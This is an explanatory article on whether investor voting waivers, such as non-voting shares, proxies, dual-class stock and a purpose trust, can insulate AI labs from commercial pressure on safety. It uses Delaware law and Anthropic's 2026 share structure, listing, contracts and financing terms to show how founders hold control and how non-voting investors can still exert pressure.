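# Can investor voting waivers insulate AI labs from commercial pressure on safety?

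## What does an investor give up by waiving votes?

A voting waiver is any arrangement, by share class or by contract, in which an investor holds a financial stake in a company but gives up some or all of the votes that usually come with it. Some AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, have raised money this way, giving investors a claim on profits but little or no say in who runs the business. Labs have also promised to test, delay, restrict or halt a model under given conditions, and these safety commitments can be expensive to keep. The hope is that a lab will keep them more reliably if its investors cannot vote out the people who made them. The worry is that the votes only pass to someone else, whom the same commercial interests may come to influence, an outcome usually called capture.

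Most of the relevant rules come from Delaware corporate law. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a Delaware corporation. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public under what its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls "a novel capital and corporate governance structure".

### What shareholders vote on

An ordinary share carries a vote and cash-flow rights, which are a claim on profits and on the proceeds if the company is sold. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share has one vote unless the company's charter (its founding document, the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect directors, normally once a year. The candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority, unless the company has adopted a different rule. Shareholders with a majority can usually also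 remove a director before the term ends without giving a reason, but if directors serve staggered terms, the default is that shareholders can remove them only for cause.

Apart from electing directors, shareholders vote on few matters. The SEC, the US securities regulator, gives mergers as an example of a corporate action that may need a shareholder vote. Changes to the charter generally need one too, but shareholders cannot start the process, because the board must first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and recommends it. *Shareholder Voting*, a chapter in a corporate-law textbook, describes the model as one in which "the board acts and shareholders, at most, react".

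The board has authority over everything else. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* places a company's business and affairs under the board's direction, unless the charter says otherwise. That business includes an AI lab's decision to release a model or hold it back for another month of testing, which is made by the directors or, more often, the executives who answer to them. Shareholders don't vote on releases, and a shareholder who wants to hurry one has no formal power to order it. Their votes give them influence over who sits on the board.

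Safety work takes staff, computing power and time, during which a rival may be selling. When a lab holds back a finished model, its investors bear part of the cost immediately, while the benefit of avoiding an accident goes largely to the public and never appears in the accounts. Investors with enough votes can elect directors who will release sooner. They may not need to hold the vote, because directors who expect to lose may give way beforehand. Investors do notice such trade-offs. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose could lead some of them to discount the stock.

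### The devices

The simplest arrangement is the non-voting share, which has cash-flow rights but no vote except where the law requires one. A company creates non-voting shares by including them as a class in its charter. Fox Corporation, the American broadcaster, has non-voting Class A shares and Class B shares with one vote each. Snap, Snapchat's owner, went public in 2017 with Class A shares that generally carry no vote.

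An investor can also keep ordinary voting shares and sign away their use by contract. Delaware law recognises several forms:

- A voting agreement is a signed promise between shareholders to vote as the agreement provides, or as some agreed procedure determines. The parties can use one to make an investor abstain, or to make it vote as the founders say.
- A proxy authorises another person to cast the votes. It lapses after three years unless it provides for a longer period, and the shareholder can normally revoke it. It becomes irrevocable only if it says so and if the person holding it has a sufficient legal interest in the shares or the company.
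- A voting trust goes further: the shareholder transfers the shares themselves to a trustee, who votes them for as long as the agreement lasts.

Dual-class shares have a similar effect. The company issues two or more classes of stock with different votes per share, and the founders usually hold the class with more votes. Snap's Class C, for example, has ten votes per share. Some companies add a sunset clause, which ends the special voting rights after a certain date or event. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that listed that year, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Buyers of the low-vote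 class have in practice waived their votes, even though each of their shares still carries one. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic, in its filing, warns buyers of its public Class A shares that their votes will generally not change the result of a shareholder ballot.

A special share held by a trust separates votes from money altogether. A Delaware charter can give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. The class may consist of a single share with no claim on profits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), which has no financial stake, holds such a share and uses it to elect a majority of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust is a purpose trust, meaning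 its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of the named beneficiaries that most trusts have. By their account, the founders wanted a structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit. Industrial foundations, which are self-governing foundations that hold the controlling votes of a business company, are a much older use of the same idea.

Voting waivers are often discussed alongside lock-ups, which are promises not to sell shares for a set period. When a company goes public, lock-ups typically bind employees, their friends and family, and venture capitalists, according to the SEC's *Initial Public Offerings*. The period generally remains 180 days, according to *Market Trends 2024/2025* (Pinedo, Perry and Son, 2025). A lock-up does not by itself affect votes. An investor under one can still vote against every director on the ballot, and may have more reason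 to because it cannot sell. The holder of a freely tradable non-voting share can sell at any time but cannot vote.

### Where the votes go

Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each. Investors hold 60, founders hold 10, and other holders, such as employees and early backers, have 30. The investors then swap their shares for non-voting ones, leaving 40 votes, of which the founders hold a quarter. The gap between a holder's percentage of the votes and its percentage of the cash-flow rights is called the wedge.

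| Holder | Cash-flow rights | Votes before | Votes after | Wedge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 60% | 60% | 0% | −60 points |
| Founders | 10% | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| Others | 30% | 30% | 75% | +45 points |

The wedges sum to zero because a waiver only redistributes votes. Those votes may not go to the people the parties intended. In this company, the other holders gain the most and now have three quarters of the votes. If they are hundreds of employees who rarely agree, the founders may be the strongest bloc with their 25%. If they are a single venture fund, that fund now controls the company with 30% of the money at stake, and it may want faster growth just as much as the investors who waived their votes.

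These numbers change substantially with the device used. If the investors keep their voting shares but contract to vote as the founders direct, the founders control 70 votes out of 100. If no one waives votes but the founders' shares carry ten votes each, the founders have 100 votes out of 190, or about 53%, and a wedge of roughly 43 points. If the founders hold ten-vote shares and the investors hold non-voting shares, the founders have 100 votes out of 130, or about 77%. In every case the founders are still entitled to only 10% of profits, so they bear a tenth of the financial cost of a delay they may have the power to impose and receive a tenth of the gain from rushing.

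If investors promise to abstain instead of taking non-voting shares, Delaware's default rules still count their 60 shares as entitled to vote, so those shares stay in the total used to calculate a majority. Most charter amendments, and the removal of a director before the term ends, need a majority of all the stock entitled to vote, which is at least 51 of the 100 shares. Only 40 are available, and this shortfall largely freezes the charter and makes sitting directors very hard to remove between elections. If the investors had taken non-voting shares, 21 votes would have been enough for either step. Elections still work because the candidate with the most votes wins, provided that enough shares attend the meeting to make it valid. The freeze might appeal to someone who wants to protect a safety-minded board, though it would protect a careless board equally well.

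### What a waiver leaves in place

Delaware lets a charter remove shareholders' right to vote on any corporate matter, with one exception. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the holders of a class of shares, including non-voting shares, may vote as a separate class on a charter amendment that would alter the powers, preferences or special rights of their shares to their disadvantage. If the board in the example wanted to cut the dividend rights that the charter gives the investors' class, it would need the consent of the holders of at least 31 of the class's 60 shares. The class also votes separately on changes to its par value (a nominal figure that the charter may assign to each share) and to the number of shares the company may issue in that class, though a charter can opt out of the vote on the number of shares.

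Investors who waive their votes can still block a charter amendment that directly worsens the terms of their class, but not much else. In 2022 Fox and Snap amended their charters to shield their officers from damages for carelessness, without asking their non-voting holders. Two of those holders sued. They argued that the ability to sue an officer was one of the "powers" of their shares, so the class should have had a vote. Chief Justice Seitz (2024), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, rejected the argument. On his reading, the class vote covers the features that the charter gives to a class, including those the statute supplies by default, but not rights that come with owning stock in general. Seitz relied on a 1942 decision, *Dickey Clay*, in which a company had increased the number of shares ranking ahead of its common stock.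 The common holders got no separate vote because the terms of their own shares had not changed.

Investors who waive their votes still have some access to information. Any shareholder, voting or not, may demand to inspect a company's core records, including board minutes, for a proper purpose connected with the investment.

Directors also still owe fiduciary duties, broadly to act with care and loyalty, to the company and its shareholders, including those who cannot vote. In an ordinary corporation, these duties relate mainly to shareholders' financial interests. They are broader in a public benefit corporation (PBC), the form Anthropic has chosen. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated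 public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The test for whether directors have struck the balance is lenient. A decision passes if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that delays a lucrative model for safety reasons should pass easily, and this protection is the main legal benefit of the PBC form for a cautious lab. A board that releases the model after a short review will probably pass too, because the law allows directors to put safety ahead of revenue but does not require them to in any particular case.

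The right to sue is narrower still. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the company affects or to the intended beneficiaries of its public purpose, so a member of the public who thinks a lab has neglected its mission cannot sue on that ground. Only shareholders can, and only if together they own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, at a company listed on a national exchange, stock worth $2 million if that is less. At a listed company worth $100 billion, 2% would be $2 billion of stock, so the $2 million threshold lets far more shareholders sue. Because the threshold depends on share ownership rather than voting rights, an investor who meets it can sue the board over how it balanced competing interests even after waiving every vote, and may well complain that the board gave profit too little weight. The PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two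 years on how it has promoted its purpose, but it need not make the report public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### When the shares change hands

A waiver may last only as long as the investor who made it keeps the shares. In *Daniel v. Hawkins* (Valihura, 2023), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a proxy labeled irrevocable did not bind a later owner of the shares. In 1997, Joseph Pike held all 100 shares of a company that controlled a drug venture, and his partners wanted him out. He agreed to sell 75 shares and keep the economic rights to the other 25 without their votes. He also signed the proxy, which let three other people vote all 100. More than two decades later, an investor wanted to buy the 75 shares free of it. The court's decision in her favor depended on the proxy's wording. The law firm Morris James, writing about the lower court's ruling, noted that an agreement's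 language determines whether a proxy binds later holders.

The charter determines whether non-voting shares stay non-voting when they are sold or convert into voting shares. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by its strategic business partners, that generally convert into voting stock when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. If the 100-share company had such a clause and its investors sold all 60 of their shares to outsiders, the founders' share of the votes would fall from 25% back to 10%, and the buyers, who had made no promises about voting, would have a majority.

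## How does Anthropic separate money from votes?

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, in non-voting shares that would generally gain votes if sold to outsiders. Anthropic has protected its founders against such sales with a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes no matter how many other shares exist.

### How the structure grew

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, was an early investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile published by Augment, a marketplace for private-company shares, dates the investment to 2021 and puts FTX's stake at roughly 8%. The bankruptcy estate sold the stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million. These figures don't show whether FTX could vote its shares, so the stake is weak evidence of an early voting waiver.

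Amazon's and Google's stakes are better documented. Citing court documents, Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google held about 14% of Anthropic and was limited by contract to 15%. Amazon held preferred stock and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the notes converted when Anthropic went public and that both companies now hold non-voting stock.

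Anthropic created Class T stock, a special share class for the Trust, in 2023. The Trust's right to elect directors grew over time and has covered four of the seven board seats since February 2026. The founders had no extra votes during those years. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing a special share class for the founders to help insulate them from outside shareholders. They could not have relied on ordinary shares for this, since Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

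### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's five current classes of common stock. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of any director the Trust does not choose.

| Class | Main holders | Cash-flow rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
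| N | Strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | None | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Class F belongs to the Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders. Unlike the ten-vote shares that founders of technology companies usually keep, Class F carries a fixed percentage of the votes. In the 100-share company, founders with ten-vote shares had 53% of the votes, but they would have lost their majority as soon as the company sold ten more ordinary shares. Anthropic can sell any amount of Class A stock without reducing the 50.1%, because new Class A shares dilute only the other holders of Class A.

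*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it would be a mistake to add the powers of Class F and Class T together, because they apply to different decisions. The Trust has no say in general votes, and the Founder LLC cannot fill the Trust's seats.

Class N shares generally become Class A when sold to outsiders, and Class A never converts. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. Employees who hold Class E lose it if they go to work for a rival, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

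### Who elects the board

Class F and Class A holders together elect three of the seven directors. Dario Amodei holds one of these seats, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, holds another. Anthropic had not named the third director when Reuters saw a copy of the filing in September, according to a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Because the Founder LLC has more votes than all Class A holders combined, it can fill all three seats by itself.

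The Trust elects the other four directors, though Zinner notes that one of them needs an additional approval. Electing directors is the trustees' main formal power. According to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy, so a trustee who thought a model unsafe could not order the company to hold it back, but could help replace the directors who had allowed its release.

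The listing also removed the investors' own seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes the company's charter as it stood in early October, before the listing. According to this analysis, holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, while common shareholders elected the two Amodeis and the Trust elected four directors. The general vote, which the founders control, now fills three seats instead of two.

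The Trust's right to elect a majority of the board gives it less control while one of its seats is empty. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. During those months, three of the six directors were Trust appointees. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, according to loops. He could therefore have decided a vote that split evenly between the Trust's appointees and the other directors.

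Outside board elections, the largest decisions need the agreement of both bodies. Charter amendments generally require approval from the board, most of which the Trust chooses, and from a shareholder majority, so neither the founders nor the directors can rewrite the charter without the other's agreement.

Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where it is listed, meaning that one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq lets such companies opt out of some requirements, including having a majority of independent directors on the board.

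### The November 2026 listing

On November 17, 2026, Anthropic and its founders planned to sell 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic set the price at $83 and raised the number to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). The banks managing the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million. By the closing on November 20, buyers had paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026). The seven co-founders sold 23.6 million of those shares for about $2 billion, and the company sold the rest. Investors paid more than the planned range for stock whose votes would rarely matter, so they evidently did not need control to take part. They might have paid even more if the shares had carried ordinary voting rights.

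Alongside the public offering, seven technology companies bought 313 million Class N shares for about $26 billion:

- Google and the chip designer NVIDIA spent about $10 billion each.
- AMD spent $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion.
- Microsoft, the memory maker Micron and TSMC Partners bought the rest.

Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, and their contracts give them rights that their shares do not.

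All seven paid $83 a share, the same price as the public, for stock without a general vote. The equal price suggests that neither group of buyers valued the Class A vote much. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the companies had commercial reasons to invest, and anyone who later buys their shares will generally receive voting stock.

After the two sales, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and Google owned 13.4%, according to final prospectus figures that Zinner reports. The underwriters' extra shares reduce both percentages slightly. The two holdings were worth roughly $307 billion at the offer price, but they carry no vote in director elections.

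Directors, officers and nearly all existing shareholders agreed to limits on selling their shares, called lock-ups, for up to 180 days, the usual period. The co-founders and certain large holders agreed to up to 365 days. The lock-ups end in stages, and the first release, on the opening day of trading, covered up to 315 million shares held by directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* takes these terms from the prospectus and adds that the newly sold Class N shares have no lock-up, although securities law restricts their resale.

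### The founders' wedge

When Anthropic filed in October, its seven co-founders each owned about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion together. Anthropic's 846.8 million Public Benefit Fund shares were about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. On that basis, the founders had about 10% of the cash-flow rights. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave the group with about 2% of the cash-flow rights, compared with the 50.1% of general votes that Class F provides.

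The final share counts allow a closer estimate of the founders' stake. Bercea cites 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering and the private sale, and the underwriters' extra shares bring the total to about 13.37 billion. The founders kept about 1.66 billion, or 12.4%, after their own sales. Options, stock promised to employees and other commitments would raise the total above 18 billion and reduce the founders' stake to about 9%. The October estimate of 10% probably included many of those promised shares.

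The founders can also vote their Class A stock. If Amazon and Google own only Class N shares, they and the other six buyers in the private sale hold about 3.9 billion of them, which leaves at most about 9.5 billion Class A shares. The founders own about 17.5% of Class A. Class A as a whole has 49.9% of general votes, so the founders' stake adds almost 9 points to the 50.1% they have from Class F, for a total of about 59%. If the Public Benefit Fund's shares also count as outstanding, this total is about one point higher.

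| Holder | Cash-flow rights | General votes | Wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 12% | 59% | +47 points |
| Amazon | 14% | 0% | −14 points |
| Google | 13% | 0% | −13 points |
| Buyers in the public offering | 8% | 6% | −2 points |
| All others | 52% | 35% | −17 points |

These figures are estimates, and the columns do not sum exactly because of rounding. The shares sold in the offering form one group, even if they have since been resold.

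The investors' waiver accounts for very little of the gap between the founders' share of votes and their share of stock. If every outstanding share had one vote and Class F did not exist, the founders would have 12.4% of general votes. Making Class N non-voting raises that to about 17.5%, and adding Class F raises it to 59%. Non-voting stock stops Amazon and Google from voting, but without Class F, other shareholders could still have outvoted the founders for all three of the seats outside the Trust's control.

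The wedge between the founders' share of the votes and their share of the cash-flow rights will probably grow as they give their shares away. If they donated 80% of what they now hold, and the recipients voted independently, the founders would have about 2.5% of the cash-flow rights and 52% of the votes, a wedge of roughly 49 points. They need very little stock to keep Class F. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the Founder LLC votes.

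The founders may keep some of the votes attached to shares they donate. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits to Anthropic's filing that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities. If all later donations came with similar proxies, the founders could give up most of the money and still control about 59% of general votes. That control might last only until the charities sold the shares, since a proxy does not necessarily bind the next owner.

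### When the founders disagree or leave

The members of the Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann has been with Anthropic since its founding, and the company still calls him a co-founder, but he is not a member. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that he will not take part in deciding how Class F shares are voted. The members decide by majority, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of general votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

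If a majority of the founders cannot agree, Class F's votes generally split in the same proportions as Class A's. For example, if the founders deadlock over a merger and Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favor, Class F's votes also split 60 to 40, and the merger passes with 60% overall. A deadlock therefore lets the Class A holders decide. The founders own about 17.5% of that class, but they would presumably be voting against one another.

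Deadlock is unlikely on a yes-or-no question while all seven founders take part, but once an even number remain, a tie is enough to cause it. If three of six founders expected public shareholders to side with them, they would have little reason to compromise with the other three. Commercial pressure could return if the dispute were about delaying a profitable model and reached shareholders through an election of directors.

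A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". According to Lichtenberg, Class F ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, but the Reuters report on Ya Libnan says successors also count toward that minimum. Each founder may name several successors in order of preference, and their names are confidential. Class F therefore has no fixed end date, and the founders can prolong it by choosing successors whom investors cannot identify. If membership fell to three, two people would control the majority of general votes.

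Class T has no expiry date. If Class F ended and Anthropic changed nothing else, the Trust would still elect four directors. Class A holders would have all the general votes and could elect the other three. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, expects the Trust to run the company at that point.

The conversion of Class N would also matter much more after Class F ends. If Amazon and Google sold all their shares to outsiders today, those 3.7 billion shares would become Class A, and the founders' total vote would fall only from about 59% to 56%. Once Class F ends, the buyers of those shares would have about 28% of general votes. Even if the shares were split among many buyers, they could change the balance, because funds with similar views about growth could vote together.

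### The company's reasons and the objection

Anthropic justifies Class F by saying that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company describes its culture as "low-ego" and "truth-seeking", and tells investors that its governance may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. As evidence of restraint, it says it chose not to build image and video generators so that its computing power could go to research and safety. However, a business with scarce computing power might also forgo those products for commercial reasons.

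Reuters contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. Anthropic's arrangement spreads power among seven founders who have worked together since before the company existed. A founder who changed their mind about safety would need three others to agree before the Founder LLC voted that way. This protection is weakened because the founders share a history, an employer and a type of stock, so they may well change their minds together.

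Critics object that outside shareholders have no such check. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) sums up their position as "Shareholders Supply Capital, Not Control". Wise complains that the public must accept the founders' fitness "on faith", because no number of Class A votes can remove them from control.

The objection is right about ordinary votes, and a deadlock among the founders is the main exception. It matters less in practice than the 50.1% suggests, because the Trust would choose most of the board even without Class F. On safety, shareholders who think Anthropic is moving too fast have no more power than those who think it is moving too slowly, and if the founders came to prefer speed, cautious investors could not vote them out.

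The founders also have a large financial stake, with remaining shares worth about $137 billion at the offer price, or nearly $20 billion each. Their pledge to give away 80% would reduce this to about $4 billion each, which would still give them a strong personal interest in the share price. The charities that received the rest would have an interest in it too. Only the Trust has substantial voting power and no financial stake, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it.

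## How can investors without votes still put pressure on a lab?

Google has no vote in Anthropic's director elections, but it sells the company computing power under a contract worth at least $121.3 billion. It has also agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing if Anthropic meets certain conditions. A voting waiver applies to the shares and does not affect either agreement.

Investors without votes can refuse to fund a lab's next round, or release money only when the lab reaches set milestones. If they also supply its chips and data centers, they can enforce those contracts. Investors may also have the right to receive information, be heard by management, or veto certain decisions. They can also sell their shares, which lowers the share price and reduces the pay of staff who own stock.

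### Withholding money

A lab that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, and investors can refuse to provide it or attach conditions. This threat is strongest when few others could replace them. Anthropic's last private round had six lead investors and more than a dozen other significant ones, and large cloud companies put in $15 billion they had promised earlier, so one refusal would probably have had little effect. Anthropic would have had much more trouble raising money if many investors had refused at once because they expected a safety delay to hurt growth.

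Staged financing makes the threat more specific. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out terms that Google agreed to in March 2026. Google promised up to $20 billion, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Access depends on conditions in Anthropic's compute agreements with other companies and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the part that depends on revenue. Anthropic says it has exceeded the revenue targets before. It had drawn none of the money by the end of June. Google's $10 billion share purchase at the listing used up half of the $20 billion.

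These revenue targets are the clearest link between a supplier's money and a decision to hold back a model. If a new model would bring in $2 billion a month and Anthropic delayed it by two months, its twelve-month revenue could be $4 billion lower. If that took it below a target, Google could postpone its payment. Outsiders cannot tell how close Anthropic is to missing a target because the company blacked out the targets in the contracts it published, as Rijo found.

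Amazon and AMD tie their money to computing capacity instead. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets capacity milestones. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as certain amounts of its chips were delivered and deployed. Its $2.5 billion purchase at the listing counts toward that total, so Anthropic will receive nothing more for the early milestones and up to $2.5 billion for the later ones. Under both companies' terms, Anthropic receives money for taking on more capacity, which it must then earn enough to pay for, and not for releasing a particular model.

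Anthropic can use Broadcom's $42 billion credit line only to pay rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts that rent at about $125.2 billion over five years. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would add about $400 million a year in interest.

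### Bills that do not shrink with use

Anthropic's four largest cloud contracts differ mainly in how easily it can leave them.

| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |
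| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | 2033 | As with Google and Amazon, but it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |

Chip leases and smaller suppliers bring the total to roughly $900 billion, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, according to Zinner. Anthropic is probably bound to pay less than the total, because it could stop buying from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, long before spending $120.5 billion there.

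Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver that capacity. If Anthropic delayed a model out of caution, it would lose the model's revenue and still owe the minimums, whereas a company that rented computers by the hour could cut its bill.

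Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of the $16.28 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. Anthropic tells investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

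This pressure comes from the company's contractual obligations, so it would be the same if the founders held every vote. Anthropic's leaders, whom the waiver protects from investors, took on this exposure themselves when they agreed to the contracts. Fixed bills make some safety work cheaper, because testing a model costs almost nothing extra if it uses capacity that Anthropic must pay for and would otherwise leave idle. But when customers want more capacity than Anthropic has, every hour of testing uses capacity that Anthropic could have sold.

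### Cash on hand against the bill

Anthropic has far more money than it owes over the coming year. Mowshowitz put its money on hand at $131 billion in October, and Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale after fees. Together that is roughly $248 billion, or three and a half times the $70.7 billion due. Anthropic also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

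If Anthropic paid the whole $70.7 billion out of savings, it would have about $177 billion left. A quarter without revenue would cost it $16.8 billion at the third-quarter level, less than a tenth of the remaining savings. Delaying one model should cost much less, because the older models would keep selling.

The later years look harder to fund. About $829 billion of commitments would remain, and even if Anthropic put all its leftover savings toward them, it would need some $650 billion from customers or new financing. Spread evenly until the Amazon contract ends in April 2036, the $829 billion comes to nearly $100 billion a year, not counting salaries and other costs. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. Revenue rose 45% in that quarter, so it may pass $100 billion a year soon, but the company expects growth to slow.

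Anthropic can therefore risk offending an investor in 2027. A safety commitment that cost it a few months of sales would not force it to seek funding. One that stopped growth for two or three years might force it to ask suppliers for easier terms and shareholders for new capital, and both groups could then set conditions without holding any votes.

### The share price and the staff

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can push down the share price by selling. Anthropic would then have to issue more shares to raise new money, though it would keep the cash from shares it had already sold. Raising $10 billion would take about 120 million shares at $83 and about 241 million at half that price. At many companies, a low price also attracts a buyer who replaces the management. Anthropic's founders can block such a takeover with their majority of general votes, so a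 falling price should worry its executives less than it would worry executives elsewhere.

Employees feel a fall in the share price more directly. Cape Fear Advisors counted about 4.9 billion shares that Anthropic may have to issue beyond those already outstanding. About 1.5 billion of these are for Amazon, because a cap on its ownership allowed only some of its notes to convert into stock at the listing. The other 3.4 billion or so, worth about $280 billion at the offer price, are employee options, stock that staff have not yet earned, matching gifts to charity and shares held back from acquisitions.

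If a lab's share price stayed low for long, engineers could move to a rival whose stock was rising. Executives who fear losing them may avoid decisions that would lower the price, even if no investor has asked them to. Staff can also put pressure on a lab to keep its safety commitments, since people who joined Anthropic for those commitments may leave if it breaks them.

### Information, consultation and consent

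In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer-protection agency, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on the results, the cloud companies had several kinds of access to the labs they funded:

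- At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions.
- One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates for its partner.
- At least one partnership provided for employees to work inside the other company, which one firm called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.
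- In at least one case, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.

This kind of access helps an investor use the powers it already has, though it doesn't let the investor give orders. An investor that sees weekly sales will notice the cost of a delay early, and if it also controls the next payment, the lab has reason to take its questions seriously.

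The rule about simultaneous launches comes closest to affecting a safety decision. It could interfere with a cautious release, in which the lab first offers a model only on its own service to watch for misuse. A lab bound by such a rule would have to launch in both places at once or wait, though the rule cannot force it to release a model.

The FTC staff also described "circular spending", in which the labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud services. One cloud company wrote internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of funds. That company had less to lose from ending the partnership than its partner did, at least while AI chips were scarce.

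The staff removed names from most of this evidence, so readers cannot match each right to a particular partnership. They noted that the cloud companies had used their consultation rights to varying degrees and made no finding about illegal conduct. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from part of the report in a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025) that a second commissioner joined. The evidence is also from 2024, when Anthropic's publicly reported commitments were at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. Those minimums are now about 27 and 40 times as large, respectively.

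Consent rights are stronger than a right to be heard, because the company cannot act until the investor agrees. Venture investors commonly negotiate them for steps such as heavy borrowing, a sale of the company, or new stock that ranks ahead of theirs. A veto over borrowing could affect safety indirectly if a lab wanted to borrow to cover its costs while it held back a model. These rights usually come with preferred stock and end when it converts into common stock at a listing, as Amazon's did in November. Apart from the class vote that non-voting shares keep by law, any veto would have to come from a contract.

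### The UK's test for influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has asked whether an investor can steer an AI company without controlling its votes. UK merger law recognises three levels of control, which from highest to lowest are a controlling interest, control in practice and "material influence". Material influence is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, including its strategic direction. The CMA looks at the substance of a relationship and can find material influence even when it doesn't come from shares.

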